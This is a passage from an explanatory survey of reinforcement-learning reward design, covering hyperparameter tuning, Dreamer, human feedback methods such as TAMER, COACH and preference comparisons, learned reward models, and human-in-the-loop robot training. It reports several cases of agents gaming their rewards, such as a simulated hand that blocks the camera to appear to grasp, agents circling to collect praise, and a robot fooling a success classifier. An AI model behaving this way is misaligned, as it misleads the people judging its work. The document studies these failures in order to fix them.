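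However, performance mostly fell off gradually as a setting moved away from its best value. On the two simple tasks where Eimer and colleagues checked for interactions, the settings also had little influence on each other. Both findings make it easier for a program to search for good settings. One such program, DEHB, tries many configurations in short training runs and continues only with the promising ones. On three video games, Eimer and colleagues compared it with settings that the developers of the IDAAC algorithm had found by hand in 810 runs. DEHB ranked slightly ahead on average after both 16 and 64 runs.

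The tuning program can also overfit to the random seed. On Acrobot, where a jointed pendulum has to swing upwards and lower scores are better, DEHB found settings that scored 71 with the seed used for tuning but 341 with new ones. Tuning on several seeds didn't fix this. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend always testing the chosen settings on seeds that the search has not used.

An automatic tuner also needs a score to maximise, and someone has to supply it. If the designer uses the shaped reward, the tuner will favour whichever settings earn the most of it, even if they do so by exploiting loopholes.

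*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) used a similar program to tune the reward instead. For four simulated robots, the program adjusted the weights of the standard reward and kept whichever gave the best result on a simple metric, such as distance travelled. For comparison, a second search tuned the learning rate, the discount factor and other settings. Each search could train up to 1,000 agents.

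With SAC, tuning the reward worked better on all four robots. The gains were small on the easier ones, but the humanoid travelled nearly six times as far, a 489% improvement. With PPO, tuning the reward worked better on only two of the four. This suggests that a designer with a limited budget should often start with the reward, at least on hard tasks.

The comparison isn't entirely clean, because changing the weights can also change the overall size of the reward, which affects learning in much the same way as changing a hyperparameter. The search also started from reward terms that people had already designed, and 1,000 SAC agents needed up to two billion steps of simulation. A person still had to look at the results, because both searches improved a score on the standing task without producing a humanoid that stood up properly. The humanoid trained for height rose steadily to just above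 kneeling, while the one trained on the standard reward jumped and fell over in a loop.

### One configuration for many tasks

Another approach is to build an algorithm that needs no retuning. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, which was run with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks. Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts the outcome and reward of each action. It then trains its policy on simulated experience from this model.

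A single configuration can work because Dreamer rescales most of the quantities that differ between tasks. To predict rewards and returns, which may be around 1 in one game and in the thousands in another, it uses a compressed scale:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

On this scale, 1 becomes 0.7 and 1,000 becomes 6.9, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to a tenfold one. The prediction is converted back afterwards, so large rewards keep their value, unlike rewards that PPO's code cuts off.

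The scale of returns also affects exploration. Dreamer gives the policy a small bonus for acting randomly, and if returns run into the thousands, a bonus that works for returns of around 1 is too small to matter. Dreamer therefore divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if this gap is larger than 1. When rewards are sparse, nearly all the returns are zero, and dividing by a tiny gap would magnify the noise.

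The preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), compares Dreamer with algorithms that specialists had designed or tuned for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Dreamer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 57 | Beat the specialised algorithms, including Rainbow |
| Atari games with two hours of play | 26 | Beat all but one, which used extra techniques |
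| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | Matched the best tuned algorithm |
| DMLab, three-dimensional mazes | 30 | Beat them with about a tenth of the experience |
| Robot control from joint readings | 18 | Best result so far |
| Robot control from images | 20 | Best result so far |
| BSuite, tests of specific abilities | 23 | Best result so far |
| Minecraft | 1 | First to find diamonds from scratch without human data |

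Dreamer also worked with networks of 12 million to 400 million parameters without changes to its settings. Larger networks scored higher and needed less experience, whereas a larger network had ruined PPO's performance in Henderson and colleagues' test. PPO looks better in the preprint's comparison, where it also ran with one configuration throughout. It did clearly worse than Dreamer overall, but on ProcGen it matched the published score of a highly tuned PPO.

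Hafner and colleagues tuned Dreamer as they developed it over three generations, so that users would not have to. They also tried several other ways of balancing exploration but found no settings for them that worked everywhere. Minecraft is the most convincing test because each run took nine days on one graphics processor, which made extensive tuning impractical. With the default settings, every agent they trained found diamonds.

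Newer algorithms get similar results with less computation. Fujimoto and colleagues' MR.Q ran on 118 tasks from four benchmarks with one set of hyperparameters. Its scores were competitive with both specialised and general algorithms, and it trained much faster than Dreamer. Like a world model, MR.Q learns to predict the next state and the reward, but it uses these predictions only to build a compact description of the situation, not to generate simulated experience. Its policy therefore receives the same kind of input whether the task supplies images or joint angles. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports that a related algorithm, ULD, can match or surpass algorithms that plan or train with a world model, though again only on standard benchmarks.

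In all these tests, the benchmark supplied the reward, the observations, the actions and the rule for ending an episode. Even in Minecraft, the agent earned rewards for progress through a sequence of 12 items that leads to a diamond. The researchers also used a modified rule for breaking blocks, because an agent that acts partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long.

Rescaling solves one problem from the Hungry Thirsty study. The participant who replaced a good reward with one roughly a hundred times larger would probably have lost much less with an algorithm like Dreamer. But rescaling doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward, so a better algorithm would only make the hovering arm hover more reliably.

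### Tuning on a real robot

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where a failed run wastes only computing time. On a real machine, even an efficient search is slow. The Dreamer experiments allowed 500,000 steps for each robot task that used joint readings. A real arm taking ten actions a second would need 14 hours to complete that many. At that rate, DEHB's smaller budget of 16 runs would take more than nine days without a break, and its larger one would take 37 days. The 810 runs behind IDAAC's settings would take well over a year. Repeating each run with five seeds would multiply these times by five.

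Poor settings can also damage the hardware. Too much exploration makes an arm jerk and hit things, and a learning rate that is too high can suddenly make a careful arm move violently. Wear also makes comparisons less reliable. If a USB adapter wears smooth during the search, for example, settings tested later would look better than they are. A team with several robots could run trials in parallel, but the robots would not be exactly alike.

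Designers can tune in a simulator first, but the best settings there may not be the best on the robot. An algorithm that works with its default settings is therefore even more useful on hardware. *DayDreamer* (2022) describes how an earlier version of Dreamer learned directly on four physical robots without a new algorithm.

Recorded experience could reduce the number of trials further. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. A robotics team could use the same approach to compare many settings on one set of recordings without extra wear on the robot. It would still have to collect the recordings and test the most promising policies on the robot, because a policy can exploit errors in a world model just as it can exploit errors in a reward.

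## Can people's judgements replace a written reward?

Dreamer needs little retuning between tasks, but someone still has to supply the reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) say that a lack of suitable reward functions is an obstacle to using reinforcement learning on real problems. They argue that these functions are hard to write partly because users understand what they want only implicitly. They propose learning a reward function from the user's feedback, then using reinforcement learning to train a policy on it.

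The proposal assumes that a network can learn what the user intends accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption is plausible for a backflip, which most people can recognise but few could program. It can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may take as much work as finding it. If both assumptions hold, the user doesn't have to comment on everything the agent does, and a better learning algorithm can later train on the same reward model. Leike and colleagues stress that success is not guaranteed.

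### Scoring actions as they happen

The most direct kind of feedback is to praise or criticise the agent while it acts. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It reads any feedback given since the last step. If there is none, it leaves its model alone, because the trainer may have looked away.
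2. Otherwise, it compares the feedback with what its model predicted for the recent actions, and corrects the model.
3. It takes the action for which the model now predicts the most approval.

People take a moment to react, so the program has to work out which action a key press refers to. In Mountain Car, a task in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain momentum, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER assumes the trainer is responding to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

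In a Tetris experiment, agents trained with human feedback improved quickly but did not become strong players. Nine people trained the agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best algorithms that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing after the first 100. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

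A TAMER agent is designed to choose the action for which it expects the most approval and to ignore all later approval, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This makes sense because the trainer has already considered the action's later effects when judging it. For example, a trainer might approve of the car rolling backwards up the wrong hill because they know it needs the momentum.

An agent that adds up such feedback like an ordinary reward can learn to avoid finishing its task. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone had people train an agent to reach a goal in a grid of 30 squares. People tend to give more praise than criticism, so a far-sighted agent can collect more reward by walking in circles than by reaching the goal, which ends the episode and the praise. Feedback from 86.6% of the trainers created such a loop. Performance was best at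 low discount factors, which make the agent short-sighted, and fell sharply as the factor approached 1. The bonus for progress in the corridor causes the same problem, but these trainers were not trying to write a reward function.

The trainer of a short-sighted agent has to teach it every move and can't just convey the goal. If something blocks the usual path, the agent has no reason to look for another. Knox and Stone got far-sighted agents to learn well by sending them back to the start after each success without ending the episode, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise. But those agents recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is only practical in a tiny world. When the agents mostly updated squares near their current position, as many standard algorithms do, the surplus of praise caused problems again.

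TAMER also assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whatever the agent did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's moves were fixed in advance. For two episodes it behaved badly, passably or well, and in the third it always took the same passable detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that detour an average of 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

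Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. The technical term is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then following the current policy, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the return from following the policy throughout. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The second action has an advantage of 1 and deserves praise while the agent always takes the first, but its advantage falls to −1 once the agent always takes the third. The third action then has an advantage of zero, which would explain why trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, although they may also give less because they get tired.

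COACH makes praised actions more likely and criticised ones less likely, without using a reward model. A trainer used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only three of the five and tended to forget earlier training. In one test, the trainer strongly rewarded the robot for staying put and later gave it a single, weaker reward for doing so again. TAMER then lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off.

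Those two minutes exclude a good deal of preparation. The researchers had hand-built image features to detect the pink ball and the orange-topped cylinder in the tasks, and one of them did the training. Live feedback also requires a person to watch while the agent learns, which is impractical when training takes thousands of hours of experience.

### Showing the robot what success looks like

A user can instead supply photographs of the finished task. A classifier, a network that sorts images into categories, learns to distinguish these from images of failure. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability of success that the classifier assigns to an image, so a probability of 1% gives a reward of −4.6, 50% gives −0.7, and 100% gives 0.

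The agent soon finds images that fool the classifier. In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a robot was supposed to push an object onto a marker. Instead, it moved its arm into a position that was not in the classifier's training data, and the classifier gave it a success probability of 1.0 even though it had not completed the task. To prevent this, the user would have to provide examples of every possible kind of failure in advance.

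*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combines two remedies. The first, an existing method called VICE, uses the robot's experience as examples of failure. Whenever the robot finds a new way to fool the classifier, VICE adds those images to the failures and the trick stops working. It also adds images of genuine successes, but the classifier can't separate these from the user's photographs of success, so they keep a fairly high reward. On its own, VICE may need thousands of photographs.

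The second remedy is to ask the user. At regular intervals, the program picks the image that the classifier has rated most highly since the last question and asks the user whether it shows success. A robot can exploit only failures that the classifier mistakes for successes, so the highest-rated images are the most worth checking.

They tested the combination on a real robot arm that received only camera images. For each task, the user supplied 80 photographs and answered 25 to 75 questions, and the robot trained for 90 minutes to four hours. The table shows how often the trained arm succeeded in ten trials.

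| Task | Both remedies | Questions only | VICE only | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

People's judgements can be better than a formula for a task such as draping a cloth. A robot arm rewarded for bringing its gripper close to a target position moved there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth. A formula that accounted for wrinkles would be much harder to write. The user did not have to write one, but had to be available throughout training to answer a question every two to five minutes.

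Photographs of the end state can't show how the robot should get there. They would work for the charger if the images showed whether the plug was fully in or a millimetre short, but the arm could not learn from them to insert the plug gently.

### Choosing between two clips

Short video clips capture the manner of a movement as well as its result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents by showing people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. Three processes run at the same time:

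1. The agent acts, and an ordinary algorithm trains its policy on the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this experience. A person prefers one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the answers so far.

The answers contain no numbers, so the method needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward at each step, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

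$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's answer. If the person chooses the first clip, the penalty is 0.31. If they choose the second, it is 1.31, and training changes the network's predictions more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the first clip's probability from 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps one mistaken answer from having too much influence.

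Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference matters. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't show whether an ordinary step is worth +1 or −1. This is harmless if every episode has the same length. But if the agent can end an episode early, the sign of that value determines whether the agent tries to prolong the episode or cut it short, as with the arm that hovers in front of the socket.

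The formula also treats people's errors as random noise. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, warns that ignoring people's systematic biases can lead to a poor estimate of what they prefer. For example, if viewers consistently favour fast movements because these look impressive, more such answers will only make the model more confident that speed is the aim.

### What do the judgements cost?

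Christiano and colleagues first trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the agents. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In one task, a four-legged robot learned better from people's comparisons than from error-free ones calculated from the true reward. This was apparently because the plain-English instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which served as useful reward shaping.

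Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Agents trained with artificial judges that always answered correctly did almost as well as those trained on the true reward on Pong and BeamRider, but never matched them on Breakout or Space Invaders. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

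Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25.

The best-known comparison with reward engineering involves a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered some 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand:

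$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,m + 0.05\,v)$$

where $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is height, $m$ measures how strongly the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving, and $v$ is backward speed. It worked, but the backflips looked less elegant.

This is one task, tried by the people who developed the new method, and the saving was about an hour. The two hours also don't include the time spent building the system that learns from comparisons. The saving in expertise may matter more. Writing that formula requires knowing what the robot's sensors measure and guessing three constants, whereas the contractors in the other experiments received only a short description of each task.

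Later work needed far fewer answers. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two main changes. Before people answer any questions, the agent explores with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has seen, so that the first clips show more than random twitching. The program also keeps all the agent's experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes, which lets it use SAC instead of an algorithm that discards old data.

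On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward after 1,400 answers. A version of the 2017 method with PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. These answers came from a program that never made mistakes, so people would probably need to give more. But the researchers also trained some behaviours using their own answers, including a backflip that took 50.

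| Behaviour | Source | Human input |
|---|---|---|
| Backflips, simulated | Christiano and colleagues | 900 comparisons |
| Running on one leg, simulated | Christiano and colleagues | 800 comparisons |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | Christiano and colleagues | 1,300 comparisons |
| Backflip, simulated | Lee and colleagues | 50 comparisons |
| Waving a front leg, simulated | Lee and colleagues | 200 comparisons |
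| Walking on both legs, simulated | Lee and colleagues | 200 comparisons |
| Pushing a mug, real arm | Singh and colleagues | 80 photographs, 25 answers |
| Shelving a book, real arm | Singh and colleagues | 80 photographs, 75 answers |

Of the results in the table, the walking result best supports using human judgement. The two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg. A person watching could see at once that this was wrong, and 200 comparisons fixed it.

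Work from 2026 reduces the human input further. The Lunar Lander study needed an expert to judge only 15 pairs of clips, because the judgements were used only to check hand-set weights. Müller and Kudenko replaced the human judge with a vision-language model.

### When the learned reward is wrong

An agent trained on people's judgements learns to produce whatever people approve of, including things that only look right. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this case by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the judges see depth. But as with the circling boat, somebody had to notice the problem first.

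The reward model can also be wrong about situations that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training mostly prevents such failures, because people soon see and judge clips of the new behaviour.

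Even then, a poor reward model can produce a good policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, they trained the original agent for between one and eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Agents with more training ran better, but new agents trained on their reward models did worse.

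This is probably because a well-trained agent supplies mostly clips of good running. The reward model learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. The original agent doesn't have this problem because it learned from earlier versions of the reward model, which people (or here, a program standing in for them) were correcting as the agent improved.

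A simpler test used a grid with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the predicted rewards there were close to guesswork, and some squares had higher predictions than any reward in the inner room. New agents trained on a single network sometimes headed for those squares and earned almost nothing. Averaging the predictions of five networks solved the problem, because their errors tended to cancel out. McKinney and colleagues caution that these are small environments with artificial judges, so what helps there may not help elsewhere.

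This weakens one of the advantages Leike and colleagues hoped for, which was that a better algorithm could reuse an existing reward model. The user may have to supply new judgements for it. Hand-written rewards have a similar weakness, since Booth and colleagues found that the best reward for one algorithm was often poor for another.

A reward model can predict rewards accurately on data it has not seen and still produce a bad policy, so checking that accuracy is not a sufficient safeguard. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that for any fixed average error, however small, there are realistic sets of data on which a model can stay within that error and still produce a policy with high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch.

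Suppose that rewards in the charger task run from 0 to 1, and that 10 of 10,000 test steps show the arm pressing the plug against the rim of the socket. The reward model wrongly gives these ten steps a reward of 1, as if the plug were in, and is right about all the others. Its average error is only 0.001, but an arm trained on this model can reach the rim, stay there and collect the full predicted reward without ever inserting the plug. The average error is low because these steps are rare in the test data, but training can make them common because it moves the arm towards steps that the model overrates.

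Fluri and colleagues also proved that, for any given dataset that covers every situation, a low enough error does guarantee low regret. In the example, an average error of 0.0001 would limit the overrating of those ten steps to 0.1. But if only one step in 10,000 showed the plug at the rim, the same error would again allow the full mistake. The required accuracy therefore depends on how rare the dangerous situations are in the data, which a designer seldom knows. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving too far from its original behaviour, a common precaution with language models.

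### What engineering remains?

No single rule for choosing which questions to ask people has worked everywhere. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Lee and colleagues found that asking about uncertain pairs helped with a four-legged robot but made no difference on two easier tasks. Singh and colleagues, who trained success classifiers, found that asking about the most uncertain images worked poorly, and asked about the most promising ones instead.

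Longer clips give more information per answer but take longer to watch, and people need a moment to understand even a very short one. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which people spent most of their effort watching the clip rather than getting oriented. They also had to choose how quickly to reduce the rate of questions during training and how strongly to guard the reward model against overfitting. They left the learning algorithms' standard settings almost unchanged, but had to increase exploration on the robot tasks because an agent whose reward keeps changing can settle on a behaviour too early. Singh and colleagues blended pairs of images and their labels during training so that the classifier's output would rise gradually instead of jumping from failure to success. This gave the robot a denser reward but added a setting for the amount of blending.

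Most of the environment shaping remains as well. The robot tasks in the 2017 experiments normally end when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues removed this rule because it reveals part of the task. Outside an experiment like this, a designer would usually want to keep it, since Park and colleagues found that early termination made a large difference for the simulated humanoid and the robot hand. But the designer would then have to decide separately how much reward an ordinary step should get, because that can't be determined from the comparisons.

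People also can't judge aspects of behaviour that they can't see. The standard robot tasks penalise high motor torques, but Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty because torque doesn't show in a video. On a real walking robot, limiting torque protects the motors, so an engineer would have to write the penalty by hand or impose a torque limit as a constraint.

Comparisons are also poor at measuring very large differences in value, such as the crash penalty of about 180,000 in the driving example. Nearly everyone would prefer a clip of a normal crossing to a clip of a crash, but the Bradley-Terry formula already predicts this choice 99.995% of the time when the difference is 10, so a few thousand comparisons could not distinguish 10 from 180,000. A two-second clip also can't show the 100,000 safe crossings that would have to be weighed against one crash, so the designer still has to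 state an acceptable crash rate.

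## What does learning from scratch cost, and how much do demonstrations and corrections save?

The agent still has to find good behaviour by trial and error, whether its reward comes from a formula, photographs or people's choices between clips. If it learns from scratch, starting with a random network and no examples, this can take an enormous amount of experience. The agent may have to gather that experience again if the designer changes the reward.

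OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, is an extreme case. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it learned from about two million frames every two seconds. That adds up to some 16 trillion frames over 180 days of training. This is about 16,000 years of play if these are the game's own frames, at 30 per second, or 66,000 years if they are the agent's steps, each of which spans four frames.

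Simpler games take less computation, but still a lot. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) say in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* that the usual Atari experiment, at least five runs on each of more than 50 games, takes more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. A typical run lasts 200 million frames, or 39 days of play at 60 frames per second, so five runs on each of 50 games add up to about 26 years of play. They estimate that repeating AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft, would cost several million dollars.

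A computer can collect this much experience because it runs many games at once and restarts them instantly. A robot has to make every attempt in real time, pause for resets, and risk wear and damage. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* argues that research advances are often hard to use in real systems because they depend on assumptions that rarely hold there. Instant resets are one such assumption. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a post by a robotics company, describes a two-hour session of learning to plug in an Ethernet cable that produced only 15 minutes of robot data because resets and other overhead took up the rest. At that ratio, the 14 hours of movement in a 500,000-step run would take nearly five days.

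Berner and colleagues wrote their reward once, at the start of the project, using the team's knowledge of the game. It covered winning as well as events such as character deaths and resource collection. They made only minor adjustments later and report that their first choice worked fairly well. Their experience suggests that not every hard task needs months of reward tuning, although they say they couldn't investigate every detail of the training system.

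### Reusing earlier policies

Berner and colleagues changed the training process, the network or the version of the game about every two weeks. They could not restart training each time, so they carried the trained policy over with a set of techniques they call surgery. If the agent gains a new observation, for example, the program enlarges the network so that the policy at first behaves exactly as before. Training then continues.

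OpenAI estimates that restarting training after each of some 20 major changes would have taken 40 months, instead of the 10 it took with "surgery", which means carrying the trained agent over to the changed setup. It admits that in practice it would have made fewer changes. Surgery sped up development, but it produced a weaker player than training from scratch on the final design. After the championship match, the team trained a fresh agent, called Rerun, on that design. Rerun used about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, which had levelled off at a lower skill.

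Agarwal and colleagues argue that researchers should make such reuse routine. In one experiment, they took a DQN agent that had already played 200 million frames and trained it further with a newer optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network. After 20 million more frames, it matched an agent trained from scratch with that optimiser for 400 million. Counting the original 200 million frames, the saving is a little under half, but a laboratory that already has the old agent needs to run only the last 20 million.

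Further training of this kind usually requires keeping the same network. To switch to a different one, Agarwal and colleagues use the old policy as a teacher. Their algorithm, QDagger, first trains the new agent on recordings of the teacher. The new agent then plays on its own, with an extra term in its training objective that pushes its choices towards the teacher's. This term fades during training so that the new agent can outperform the teacher.

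In tests on ten Atari games, each QDagger student played 10 million frames, a fortieth of its teacher's experience, and had no help from the teacher after the first six million. The students beat their teachers in 75% of runs. A student without a teacher got only about 39% of the way from random play to the teacher's score, and none of five existing methods for using a teacher or its recordings matched the teacher. The saving was smaller when the student's design was much stronger than the teacher's. Even with a teacher's help, Rainbow using a modern network needed 50 million frames to nearly match what it achieved alone in 100 million.

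None of this helps with a task that nobody has trained an agent on. If the old policy learned from a faulty reward, the new agent will probably start with the same flaws.

### Learning with a person at the controls

For a new task, a person can supply the starting knowledge. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, by Jianlan Luo and three colleagues at Berkeley, presents a system called HIL-SERL that learns from demonstrations and corrections. A correction means that a person takes over from the robot during an attempt and shows it the right action. Training a real arm on a new task works like this:

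1. The researchers choose cameras, crop the images to the relevant area and shrink them to 128 by 128 pixels. A network that has already learned from ordinary photographs turns each image into a compact description.
2. A person steers the arm by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these supplies a sparse reward for success.
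3. The person demonstrates the whole task 20 to 30 times.
4. The arm practises. Its learning algorithm is off-policy, which means that it can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose. Half of each training batch comes from the human data and half from the data collected during practice.
5. The person watches, and takes over with a three-dimensional mouse when the arm gets stuck or is about to fail. The program adds these corrections to both sets of data, but adds the arm's own actions only to the practice data. As the arm improves, the person steps in less often and eventually stops.

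The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, but even a low error rate can produce frequent false successes. If a classifier mislabeled 1% of failure images as successes, and these errors were independent, an attempt of 100 steps would contain at least one false success 63% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore collected extra examples of the classifier's mistakes where necessary. For tasks that involve grasping, they also added a small penalty for using the gripper, so a person still wrote part of the reward.

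They trained policies for 12 tasks, some of them stages of a larger assembly, and tested each policy 100 times. The table shows eight of the tasks.

| Task | Hours of training | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB cable and plug it in | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% |
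| Fit a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Thread a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

Imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average across all 12 tasks. For ten of them, the imitation policy used HG-DAgger, which trains a policy to copy a person's actions without any reward. It had the same number of demonstrations and attempts as HIL-SERL, and a similar number of corrections. For the other two tasks, Jenga and flipping, the imitation policy had 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively, but no corrections. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation.

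Every task except the timing belt took between 1 and 2.5 hours. The 12 runs add up to about 24 hours, not counting any earlier failed runs. A system with a perfect score in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which could matter on a production line.

### What do the corrections add to the reward?

Luo and colleagues retrained the system on three tasks without some of its human input. Without demonstrations or corrections, the arm never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card 48% of the time, never fitted the dashboard part, and flipped the object every time. With corrections and far fewer demonstrations, it always succeeded at all three. Correcting a whip in mid-swing would be impractical, but the Jenga task also needed no corrections, only 30 demonstrations.

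Corrections therefore seem to help most with tasks where the robot must react to small errors. Suppose the memory card has tilted in the gripper and jammed against the slot. The sparse reward doesn't indicate how to free it. A correction shows the arm how to back off, straighten the card and try again. Demonstrations seldom include this recovery because a skilled operator rarely gets stuck in the same way.

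A correction also makes the agent more likely to succeed by chance. In the earlier example of 20 two-way choices, if a person makes the first 17 correctly, the agent's chance of success rises from about one in a million to one in eight.

However, Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly guiding the arm all the way to success, because this can make training unstable. When a person always finishes the task from a given state, the program overestimates that state's value, even if the policy can't yet finish from there itself.

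The reward lets the arm do better than the person correcting it. An imitation policy copies slow or clumsy corrections along with good ones. HIL-SERL instead uses those corrections to learn which actions lead to success, and discounting favours quicker routes.

Practice also taught the arms to recover from disturbances. When the researchers forced a gripper open during a task, the arm picked the object up again and continued. But they did not vary the surroundings much or test the policies in unstructured places such as homes. They are unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks, and each new task requires a new training run.

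### Practice for a pretrained robot model

Physical Intelligence begins with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such models usually learn by copying demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a post that accompanies a paper of the same name, explains why models trained this way often succeed but are seldom reliable. A small error, such as slightly misplacing the gripper, creates a situation the demonstrations did not cover, where the model is more likely to make a bigger error.

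The company's remedy is RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe in detail. After pretraining and some demonstrations of the new task, the robot goes through one or more rounds of practice:

1. It attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict the return from each moment onwards.
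3. The program uses these predictions to work out which actions went better than expected.
4. The robot's model trains on all the data, good and bad, with a line of text added to its input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is working, this line always says "positive".

The technique in the last step is called advantage conditioning. It lets the model learn from bad attempts without copying them. The reward is almost the same for every task:

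$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

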